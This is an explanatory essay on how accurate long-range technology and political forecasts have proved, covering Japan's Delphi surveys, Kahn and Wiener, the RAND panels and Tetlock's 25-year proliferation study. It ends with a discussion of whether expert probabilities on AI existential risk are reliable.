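Most scenarios are too vague for later events to prove wrong. But since the 1960s, specialists have published thousands of dated forecasts of particular technologies, and many of those dates have passed. Several researchers have checked such forecasts and found success rates ranging from under half to about 70 per cent. Much of that difference comes from the standards used to judge success.

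### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the largest record of long-range technology forecasts. Its first five national Delphi surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, contain 4,320 topics, though some appear more than once. Each topic briefly describes something people might achieve within thirty years. For example, experts in the 1992 survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. Between 1,300 and 2,500 people answered each survey.

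In 2009, twelve panels of experts rated each topic in all five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that they rated about 70 per cent of the topics as at least partly realised. The panels did not compare expected years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year a technology arrived.

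Far fewer topics came true in full. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所), compares the ratings judges gave each survey a little under twenty years after it came out. The study also sorts the topics by how soon experts had expected them and by whether they concerned a technology's widespread use or an earlier stage, such as development. The institute works on the surveys for NISTEP.

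| Survey | Rated in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected soon | Topics about widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% | 19% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% | 25% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% | 26% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% | 27% |

The share of topics rated fully realised fell with every survey, but the questions also became harder, so the fall does not show that Japan's experts became worse forecasters. By 1992 experts expected almost none of the topics to be realised soon. The share of near-term topics hardly changed between 1971 and 1982, so it cannot explain the drop between those surveys, but the share of topics about widespread use rose from 19 to 31 per cent. Widespread use depends on social conditions as well as engineering, and judges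 mostly rate such topics as partly realised. The judges' standards may also have changed, since the share they rated as not realised fell from 36 to 16 per cent between the first two reviews, a large change for surveys six years apart.

More topics become fully realised as the years pass, but Yokoo found that the unrealised share, about 30 per cent, does not shrink. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) concludes that these topics will probably either never be realised or turn into something different from the original idea.

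NISTEP's newest evaluation is *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* by 黒木 and 横尾 (August 2023). *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (未来工学研究所, 2022) describes research that NISTEP commissioned on the same question. The researchers assessed 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the 2001 survey, 384 that appeared only in the survey before it, and 147 from 1992 that earlier judges had rated as not realised. They looked for press releases and news reports, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the topics they could not settle, and then held meetings of specialists in each field. Again, about 70 per cent were rated fully or partly realised.

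The 147 old failures make that figure hard to compare with earlier ones. The rate for the other 1,449 topics would be about 77 per cent if none of the old failures had come true by the new review, and about 67 per cent if all of them had. So, counting partial successes, the newer surveys did about as well as the older ones, or somewhat better.

Success also depends on the field. Topics in health care, life science and the environment have done well if partial success counts, and information technology has a high share of full successes. Transport and energy have done worst. NISTEP suggests that this is because large systems need long planning and planners revise them more often. Cost was a common obstacle in transport and energy, but in medicine judges blamed technical difficulty for more than three quarters of the failures.

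### How much "partly realised" lets through

A topic could count as partly realised if some of the things it listed had happened, if it had happened from one point of view but not another, or if its wording was unclear and something like it existed. Judges need a category like this because few technologies arrive all at once, but it includes some very doubtful successes.

The 2009 judges decided that thirteen topics from the 1992 survey had arrived more than five years early, though all thirteen were only partly realised. One was the use of gene therapy for many diseases caused by defective genes, although in 2009 no regulator had yet approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease. Another was that people would help balance the Earth's heat budget by using natural energy and producing less waste heat, but the Earth was still gaining heat in 2009 and has continued to since.

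According to Yokoo, roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had dated later than a review were already at least partly realised when it took place. Whether the experts of 1992 were too optimistic depends on whether these cases count. Of all the topics in the 1992 survey, 68 per cent were at least partly realised by 2009. The experts must therefore have expected more than half of the topics by then. If they had expected only half, those topics would have contributed at most 50 percentage points and the later ones at most 15, for a total of 65.

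If the experts' dates had been unbiased, at least half of the topics due by 2009 should have arrived. Only 10 per cent of all topics were fully realised, which is less than a fifth of those due even if every success was among them. The experts were therefore far too optimistic on the strict standard of full realisation, but they look too cautious on the loose standard, by which the great majority of the topics due by 2009 had arrived. A ministry that wants to know whether a technology will be ready to use needs something close to the strict standard.

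### Dates that recede and dates that come early

Some forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the same way. In successive surveys, Japanese experts have predicted a date for preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other organs. Surveys that included the topic under two fields have two dates for it.

| Survey | Expected in practical use | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
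| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2010 | 2032 | 22 |

An unbiased panel could produce the same table, although the receding dates look like optimism. Suppose a breakthrough has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year, regardless of what happened before. There is then about an even chance of a breakthrough within 17 years, and after five years without one, there is still about an even chance within the next 17. About a quarter of such topics would still have had no breakthrough after 33 years. A receding date suggests that the experts learned little in the meantime, because a panel that saw steady progress would have brought the date closer. A single topic chosen because its date kept receding cannot show that experts are optimistic in general.

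Experts have also predicted some advances far too late. The sixth Japanese survey went out just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult body cell. The median forecast for cloning livestock that way was 2015. Experts in 1971 had come closer on a closely related topic, the production of identical laboratory animals from body cells, which they expected by 2000. Yokoo attributes the later error to the use of the median, which hides the minority of experts who can foresee a breakthrough. Of 46 life-science topics that experts in 1992 had expected after 2010, judges rated 29 as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

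Dolly the sheep was cloned sooner than experts had expected, just as mathematics advanced faster than members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected. Experts seem to give dates that are too early for large systems that someone must plan, fund and build, and too late for discoveries that one laboratory can make. But forecasts in biology are especially easy to count as "partly realised", because a promising experiment may be enough, so the lead in the life sciences is probably smaller than it looks.

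### The topics that experts choose to ask about

Committees of specialists chose the topics, mostly from lines of research they already thought promising and useful, so a success rate of 70 per cent means less than it would for topics drawn at random from everything that might happen. Whatever its forecasting skill, a committee would do very well if it listed only projects half finished in its members' laboratories, and badly if it listed bold ideas. Yokoo replies that the surveys include difficult topics and even rival technologies that cannot all succeed, so nobody should expect 100 per cent. This is a fair explanation for the 30 per cent that failed, but it does not show how difficult the successful topics were.

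A success rate also leaves out technologies that nobody listed. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Japanese surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence. They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then fewer each time until the 2010 survey, which had none among its 832 topics. There were six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. They link the rise and fall to the booms in AI research, allowing for the few years between choosing topics and publishing results. Neural networks transformed image recognition two years after the 2010 survey, which had no AI topic to count as a success or a failure.

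Panels often foresaw what people would do with a technology better than how it would work. The 1971 survey included a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels, expected by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks, expected by 1987. Both exist on the internet, which none of the experts named. In the 1992 survey, experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004, but other technology overtook it. Rival technologies accounted for about 30 per cent of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. These panels would have helped a government judge whether people would book hotels from home, but a government that relied on them to choose a network could have lost a lot of money.

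### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Outside Japan, the best-known list of technology forecasts that has been scored is in *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, published with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It names 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the forecasts separately. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges marked each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 were for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, 3 was for “not yet”, and 5 was for a baffling prediction. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

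Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes received the highest ratings. Forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received some of the lowest.

His rule was stricter than a majority vote. If five judges think an innovation has arrived and give it a 2, and three say "not yet", the average is 2.4 and the forecast fails. A forecast that came true in 2005 also fails, whereas later Japanese reviews can count forecasts that came true late. Part of the gap between 45 and 70 per cent must come from these differences, and there is no way to tell how much.

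The record looks worst when compared with the forecasters' confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 "very likely" innovations. Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65 to 90 per cent, but notes that Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have put the main hundred above 83 per cent.

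If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation on their list a 90 per cent chance, their Brier score, on the scale that Mellers and colleagues used, was 0.90, far worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. Untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure. Kahn and Wiener's list may show much insight into which technologies mattered, but their confidence was a poor guide to how many would arrive.

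### The 1964 RAND panels

Many of the forecasts that Gordon and Helmer's panels made at RAND in 1964 are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives four examples. One is a forecast of when weather forecasts would become reliable. Another is that there would be wide access to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that when this happened depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

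Some of the forecasts that are clear enough to check were badly wrong. The panels expected fusion power by 1986, but no power station supplies it yet. They expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by 1990, but none existed even in 2020. They also expected working apes by 2020, which nobody has bred. These examples don't give a success rate, and a generous judge could find other forecasts that came true. Japanese judges rated artificial rain for droughts as partly realised by 2009, and by their standard RAND's forecast of limited weather control by 1990 might also pass.

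### Numerical methods and expert judgement

Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He found only a few systematic evaluations of large collections of forecasts, including Albright's and one by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013). Fye and colleagues gathered technology forecasts from many published sources and tested whether accuracy depended on factors such as method, subject and time horizon.

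Fye and colleagues found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those from judgement. However, expert methods had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, whether or not the timing was right. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best for predicting when.

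Forecasters do not choose between trend extrapolation and expert judgment at random. They can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, and things that people have measured for years tend to change slowly. The questions without data went to experts. Expert lists also leave out most of what the experts think impossible, which raises the share that comes true, as in Japan. Gordon and Helmer's panel on machine intelligence had no trend to extend, and a government asking about a new technology will often have none either.

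Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts alone from Mullins (2018), one of the team behind the 2013 paper. Mullins registered the plan in advance and published the forecasts in a spreadsheet. The two numerical forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes look good, as both were within 4 per cent of the actual figure. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.15 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and it was about 370.

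Most of the final figure already existed when the forecasters made these estimates, though. Carbon dioxide stood at about 327 parts per million in 1972, so the forecaster expected a rise of 53, about a quarter more than the actual rise of about 42. The forecast of population growth was about a tenth too high. The error was much larger where the trend itself changed. In 1967 a forecaster expected installed power in the European Economic Community to grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. If this meant nuclear power, as seems likely from the 1970 figure, the six countries that were members at the time reached only about a quarter of the forecast.

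Kott and Perconti (2018) were more encouraging, rating the overall accuracy of several writers' 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as weapons. This agrees with Albright, with the high share of full successes for information technology in Japan, and with Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. The pattern is probably real, since it appears in four collections of forecasts.

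A likely reason is that computing power grew at a steady rate for decades, so forecasters who trusted the trend were usually right about what it would make possible. The trend would help in forecasting the cost of calculation or the spread of sensors. It gives less reason to trust forecasts of when machines will match human abilities, although these are also forecasts about computing. The RAND panel got those wrong by decades, and the recent AI panel got them wrong by several years in the opposite direction.

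Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) came closest to a plain test of Delphi, evaluating Delphi forecasts about thirty years after the panels made them. That time span is closer to what governments need than the short experiments on Delphi, but Muehlhauser thinks the evaluation has many of the same weaknesses as the others, including the lack of any standard for how hard the forecasts were.

### Worse than a random guess

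Fye and colleagues also drew a much harsher conclusion, that long-term forecasts have "a worse success rate than a random guess" (quoted in Tarsney, 2023, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*).

Forecasters can do worse than chance if they all make the same mistake, such as always naming dates that are too early, because random guesses would sometimes be late enough to be right. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That makes this explanation less convincing and gives more reason to doubt the comparison with chance.

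Muehlhauser does not find the random baselines of the 2013 and 2018 studies convincing. Such baselines are hard to set in general, because a random guess's chance of being correct depends on the range of years it is drawn from. Suppose an expert in 1980 forecasts when a technology will arrive, judges accept forecasts within five years of the actual date, and the technology arrives in 2008. A random guess between 1981 and 2010 has a 27 per cent chance of being accepted, because eight of the thirty years are close enough. A guess between 1981 and 2080 has an 11 per cent chance, because eleven of the hundred years are. Experts who were right 20 per cent of the time would do worse than chance on the first range and much better on the second. If the technology might never arrive, some of the random guesses must also be "never", and somebody has to decide how many.

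Geopolitical forecasting contests avoid this problem by giving every question a fixed set of answers, so a random guess is right half or a third of the time. For technology forecasts, Muehlhauser would prefer to compare the experts with a simple trend or with a poll of educated people taken at the same time. Almost nobody ran such a poll. The closest is Sackman's survey of students, who put the events from RAND's 1964 study in much the same order as its panels had, but he surveyed them about ten years later.

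The claim that long-term forecasts are worse than random is weak, but that does not show that the forecasts are good. Tarsney also thinks the studies so far support only limited conclusions even about forecasts of ten years or more.

Yokoo compared experts' forecasts in Japan with one another, which requires no random-guess baseline, and found that topics with early expected dates generally came true more often than topics with late ones. The experts could therefore tell, to some extent, which technologies were closer, even when they were wrong about how close. Some of the early topics were probably nearly finished when the survey went out, and a well-informed newspaper reader might have sorted the topics just as well. A rough order of arrival is still useful to a ministry deciding which of several technologies to prepare for first, even if the dates are too inaccurate for a schedule.

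## How expert accuracy changes over 5 to 25 years

Governments that pay for expert forecasts want to know whether experts do better than well-informed outsiders, and how quickly any advantage fades as the horizon lengthens. Almost nobody checked this for old technology forecasts, but Philip Tetlock checked it for political forecasts, on questions up to 25 years ahead.

### What Expert Political Judgment found

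*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions for the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts usually divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The average expert did slightly better than someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome an equal chance, but slightly worse than a rule that the recent past would continue. Statistical models beat everyone, and specialists did little better than experts from other fields.

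In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner reject the popular conclusion that expert forecasts are useless, which newspapers turned into a joke that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The average expert did little better than guessing on many questions, but did better on others, and did best on questions one year ahead. The average also combined foxes, who beat random guessing, with hedgehogs, who did worse than guessing.

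The comparison with chance also put the experts at a disadvantage. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right, and he offered only sensible outcomes. An expert who could rule out a million per cent growth in GDP got no credit. The only laypeople in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than chance.

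In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser points out in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the fall was smaller than people suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that nobody can see further. The book contains almost no evidence about long-range forecasting, because only a few of its ten-year forecasts and none of its 25-year ones had come due by 2005.

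### The 25-year follow-up

Tetlock and colleagues have since scored the 25-year questions, which 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away.

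Tetlock classified participants as experts based on what they reported about their own work. In 1988, four said they had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997, eleven said they had written on proliferation and nine on border disputes or secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecasting-training experiment used a scale from 0 to 2. The benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who knows what share of the candidates will change, but not which ones, and gives every candidate that probability. Nobody could have known the share in advance, so the benchmark is hard to beat.

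| Question | Share that happened | Benchmark | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

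Across the three horizons, experts averaged 0.034 on proliferation and non-experts 0.057, a statistically significant difference. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The proliferation experts were better at discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to the rest, compared with 52 and 13 per cent from the non-experts. Both groups were well calibrated. The experts also raised fewer false alarms, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger. When experts put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

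These results depend on only three countries changing status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The 12 per cent in the table is five cases out of 42 because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and so count twice. The significance test treats each country at each horizon as a separate case, 126 in all, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. A specialist who understood South Asia and North Korea in the 1990s would score well many times for the same knowledge.

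### How fast accuracy fell

Average error grew by about 0.002 a year on proliferation and 0.005 a year on borders. Part of this growth occurred because more things happen in 25 years than in five, and Brier scores are very low when almost nothing happens. Someone who always gave proliferation a probability of zero would have scored 0.02 over five years and 0.12 over 25, with no change in skill.

Comparing forecasters with the benchmark at the same horizon removes most of this effect. The proliferation experts' error was about two thirds lower than the benchmark's at ten years and half lower at 25. For the non-experts, the margin shrank from a third to a fifth. On borders, both groups' error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at five and ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25, when knowing about particular borders improved accuracy little beyond knowing how many would change.

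*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, adds a measure that does not depend on how common the event is. This measure is the probability that a case that happened received a higher forecast than a case that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between 5 and 25 years, the proliferation experts' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-experts' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

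The five-year figures are the least informative, because the only proliferation event in that period was Pakistan's test. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30 per cent would have caught 82 per cent of proliferation events. This means that nine of the eleven experts who made forecasts about Pakistan put the probability at 30 per cent or higher.

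Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, which assumes that forecasters hold different pieces of information, did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly more accurate at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that special knowledge still helps at the shorter horizons, while most disagreement about the distant future is random error, which averaging cancels. The researchers also gave the elaborate method the true base rates, which no real forecaster would have.

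They also fitted a curve to the three horizons and extended it. On this projection, after a little more than 50 years border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50 per cent, but proliferation forecasts would still be better after 100. This is weak support for forecasting a century ahead, because many curves fit three points and always answering 50 per cent is a poor strategy for events this rare.

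### How risk adds up over the years

A 25-year probability combines the risks of many years. Suppose an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it doesn't happen in 25 years is 0.98^25, or about 0.60, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 0.40. In general, if the chance in one period is *f*, the chance over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Some people add up the yearly risks, which gives 50 per cent here and would give 100 per cent after 50 years, while others fail to adjust for the longer period and stay at 2 per cent.

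The forecasters' estimates were on average 4 percentage points higher for 10 years than for 5, and another 8 points higher for 25. Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to calculate what each person's five-year forecast implied for the later dates. For example, a person who says 20 per cent for five years should say 36 per cent for ten and 67 per cent for 25. The forecasters' actual estimates differed from the formula's values by about 8 points on average, and from simple addition by about 10. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more raised their estimates too slowly. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, although a regression found no significant link between expertise and closeness to it.

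Tetlock and colleagues think people stayed too close to their first estimate. But a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk should give a lower long-range estimate than the formula does. Suppose a country is equally likely to have a secret weapons programme, with a 4 per cent chance of producing a bomb each year, or no programme and no chance. The chance that it gets a bomb is 2 per cent in the first year and 32 per cent over 25 years, whereas the formula gives 40 per cent for a constant 2 per cent a year. Each year without a bomb is evidence that there is no programme. The same reasoning applies to a technology that may turn out to be impossible.

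A separate problem was the answer scale, which ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. When participants complained that this was too coarse for rare events, the organisers told them to round anything below 5 per cent down to zero. As a result, 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. Someone who saw a 3 per cent risk every five years, and correctly worked out 6 per cent for ten years and 14 per cent for 25, would have had to answer 0, 10 and 10. Because a five-year risk of zero compounds to zero over any period, this forecaster would appear to have ignored the formula.

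Rounding hardly changes Brier scores, because the square of a small error is tiny, but it removes information a government would want. If twenty countries each have an independent 4 per cent chance of getting nuclear weapons, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one will, yet this scale would round each country's chance to zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. On average, the proliferation experts gave 5 per cent for ten years and 40 per cent for a hundred, which is consistent with a constant risk of 5 per cent per decade. The others gave a similar 42 per cent for a hundred years but 13 per cent for ten, which would compound to 75 per cent over the century if the risk stayed constant.

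No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, so the experts, who gave lower estimates, have the better scores so far. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 to the others' 0.73. For an event that may happen only once, a better score over 25 years is weak evidence of who understood the risk better.

### The exchange with the commentators

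Besides the small samples and coarse scale, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of expertise was crude and that about 7 per cent of answers were missing. The 25-year questions were secondary to the main project, and forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. The researchers also write that whatever predictability they found came from asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

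The journal *Futures & Foresight Science* published three commentaries on the study. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast agrees that the questions favoured the forecasters, and says that if forecasting at this range is possible anywhere, it should be possible on these questions. He thinks experts did better on proliferation because it is technical and newspaper readers will overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, whereas outsiders can understand a border dispute more easily.

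Daniel Treisman's commentary, as the reply summarises it, attributes the results to how regular the causes of events are. Expertise helps when the causes are moderately regular. If they are very regular, outsiders can forecast as well as experts, and if they are very irregular, nobody can forecast well. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Treisman also argues that long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones. Economic development, for example, tends to make countries more democratic, but the effect is easier to see over decades than in any given year.

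Etel Solingen proposed that the generalists thought like "neorealists", scholars who expect states to arm themselves because no world government protects them. If so, the generalists should have overestimated the risk from capable states with dangerous neighbours, such as Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues list eight such states and find that the generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts for six of them. They take this as support for Solingen's proposal.

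A simpler explanation, suggested by their own figures, is that the generalists were a little too worried about nearly everywhere, whatever theory they held. The generalists' 25-year forecasts averaged about 4 points higher than the experts' across the eight states. The gap was also 4 points across twelve other places that neorealists would worry about less, and which also stayed non-nuclear.

History could also have turned out differently. The experts had given Iran an average 52 per cent chance of building a bomb within 25 years, so they came close to being right about it. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built one, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they also assumed an arms race spreading to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

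Poast's other objection is that good theories of politics make conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and western Europe stayed at peace. The forecast was therefore never tested, though Poast considers it quite accurate. The reply accepts that a policymaker who hears that Iran has a 30 per cent chance of going nuclear would rather know how tougher sanctions would change that figure. None of the scored forecasts are conditional in this way.

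None of this settled the argument between Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design a study together, each choosing hard questions for the other. Each side would also state beforehand how large an advantage it expects experts to have, and how much various results would change its mind.

### What carries over to technology

Forecasters of new technology seldom have the advantages that the proliferation experts had. In the 1990s people already knew which countries might build a bomb, because those countries had active weapons programmes, had abandoned one, or had the necessary industry. All three countries that went nuclear were among them. Forecasters of technology often have no such list of candidates, and the list in the Japanese survey of 2010 left out artificial intelligence.

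The bomb was also more than forty years old when the first group answered, and several countries had built one, so experts knew what it took. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a forecaster may need the answers to only a few questions to match the experts: whether the country has an active programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. A similar checklist might work for forecasting the spread of an existing technology, such as which countries will build a type of nuclear reactor that already runs elsewhere. Nobody has a tested checklist for forecasting the arrival of machines that can do most office work, because none have arrived yet.

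Slow change also made the task easier. Most candidates stayed as they were, so a forecaster could do well by expecting no change and picking out a few exceptions. That approach has worked poorly for recent AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found that a mathematics score passed its median forecast for 2030 four years early. The border results are probably a better guide to AI, since the causes were varied, specialists had no advantage, and by 25 years nobody did much better than the base rate. Forecasts about a technology without precedents may do even worse, because they have no base rate to start from.

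Ranking is the skill most likely to transfer to technology questions. The proliferation experts ordered a known list of candidates almost as well for 25 years ahead as for five, and the Japanese panels were also better at predicting the order than the dates. A ministry should be more cautious about forecasts of how many technologies will arrive. Even the proliferation experts gave candidates an average 25-year probability of about 18 per cent, while 12 per cent went nuclear.

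## Expert judgement on technologies with few precedents

Tetlock's proliferation experts knew which countries might build a bomb, and several others had already built one. For something nobody has ever made, some critics think governments should not use experts' probabilities at all. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this argument about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It has five steps:

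1. A reliable probability comes from past cases, from a tested theory, or from people who have shown skill at similar forecasts.
2. An event without precedent has no past cases.
3. It has no tested theory either.
4. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting it.
5. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that a sceptic could accept, so it should not act on such probabilities.

Older research supports the first and fourth steps. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters, agreed on when to trust an expert. The expert must work in surroundings with regular cues and have had long practice with good feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who forecast distant political events do not. A year later Paul Goodwin and George Wright reviewed the main forecasting methods,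 including statistical models, expert judgement and Delphi, and concluded that all of them have basic weaknesses in forecasting rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as research. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark scores, because these are no longer unique or rare events. Their argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of extinction and weaker against forecasts of when a technology will arrive.

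### Which past cases to count

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data used, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock argued that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

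People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

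Reference classes should work better for arrival dates, because many technologies have arrived. But forecasters still have to choose a class, for example when they estimate whether machines will be able to do most office work by the end of 2050, 24 years from now.

| Reference class | Record | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the whole economy as large as farming or industry | 2 in about 10,000 years | 0.5% |
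| Technologies in Japan's first five Delphi surveys | 19% fully realised in a little under 20 years, on average | 19% |
| Attempts to build human-level AI | None successful in 70 years | 25% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications | About 80% right after some 33 years | 80% |

The 25 per cent comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If every possible yearly chance of success seems equally plausible at the start, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, so *n* is 70 and *m* is 24, which gives 24/95.

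Some of these classes are worse than others. The first includes thousands of years when nobody was trying to build a thinking machine, and the last contains only technologies that two very confident forecasters had picked as likely.

The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit used to count attempts. If each year is one attempt, the rule treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good chances to succeed, although far more people and money go into AI now. If success depends on the amount of research, and the next 24 years bring three times as much research as all the years so far, the rule gives a probability of about 75 per cent instead of 25.

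Partial reference classes can therefore rule out some answers. The table makes it hard to defend the view that the chance is negligible. But past cases alone cannot settle whether the chance is 20 or 75 per cent, so the forecaster has to rely on theory or judgement.

### Theory and measurable inputs

No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. They can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability of such an impact because it concerns a purely physical system. They contrast it with attempts to forecast human-level AI by assuming that a machine will need about as many computations as a human brain and guessing how many the brain performs.

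Defenders of AI forecasts reply that some inputs are measurable and follow regular trends. Sarma and colleagues list the money investors are willing to risk, the fairly regular gains from training larger models, and the growth of computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware.

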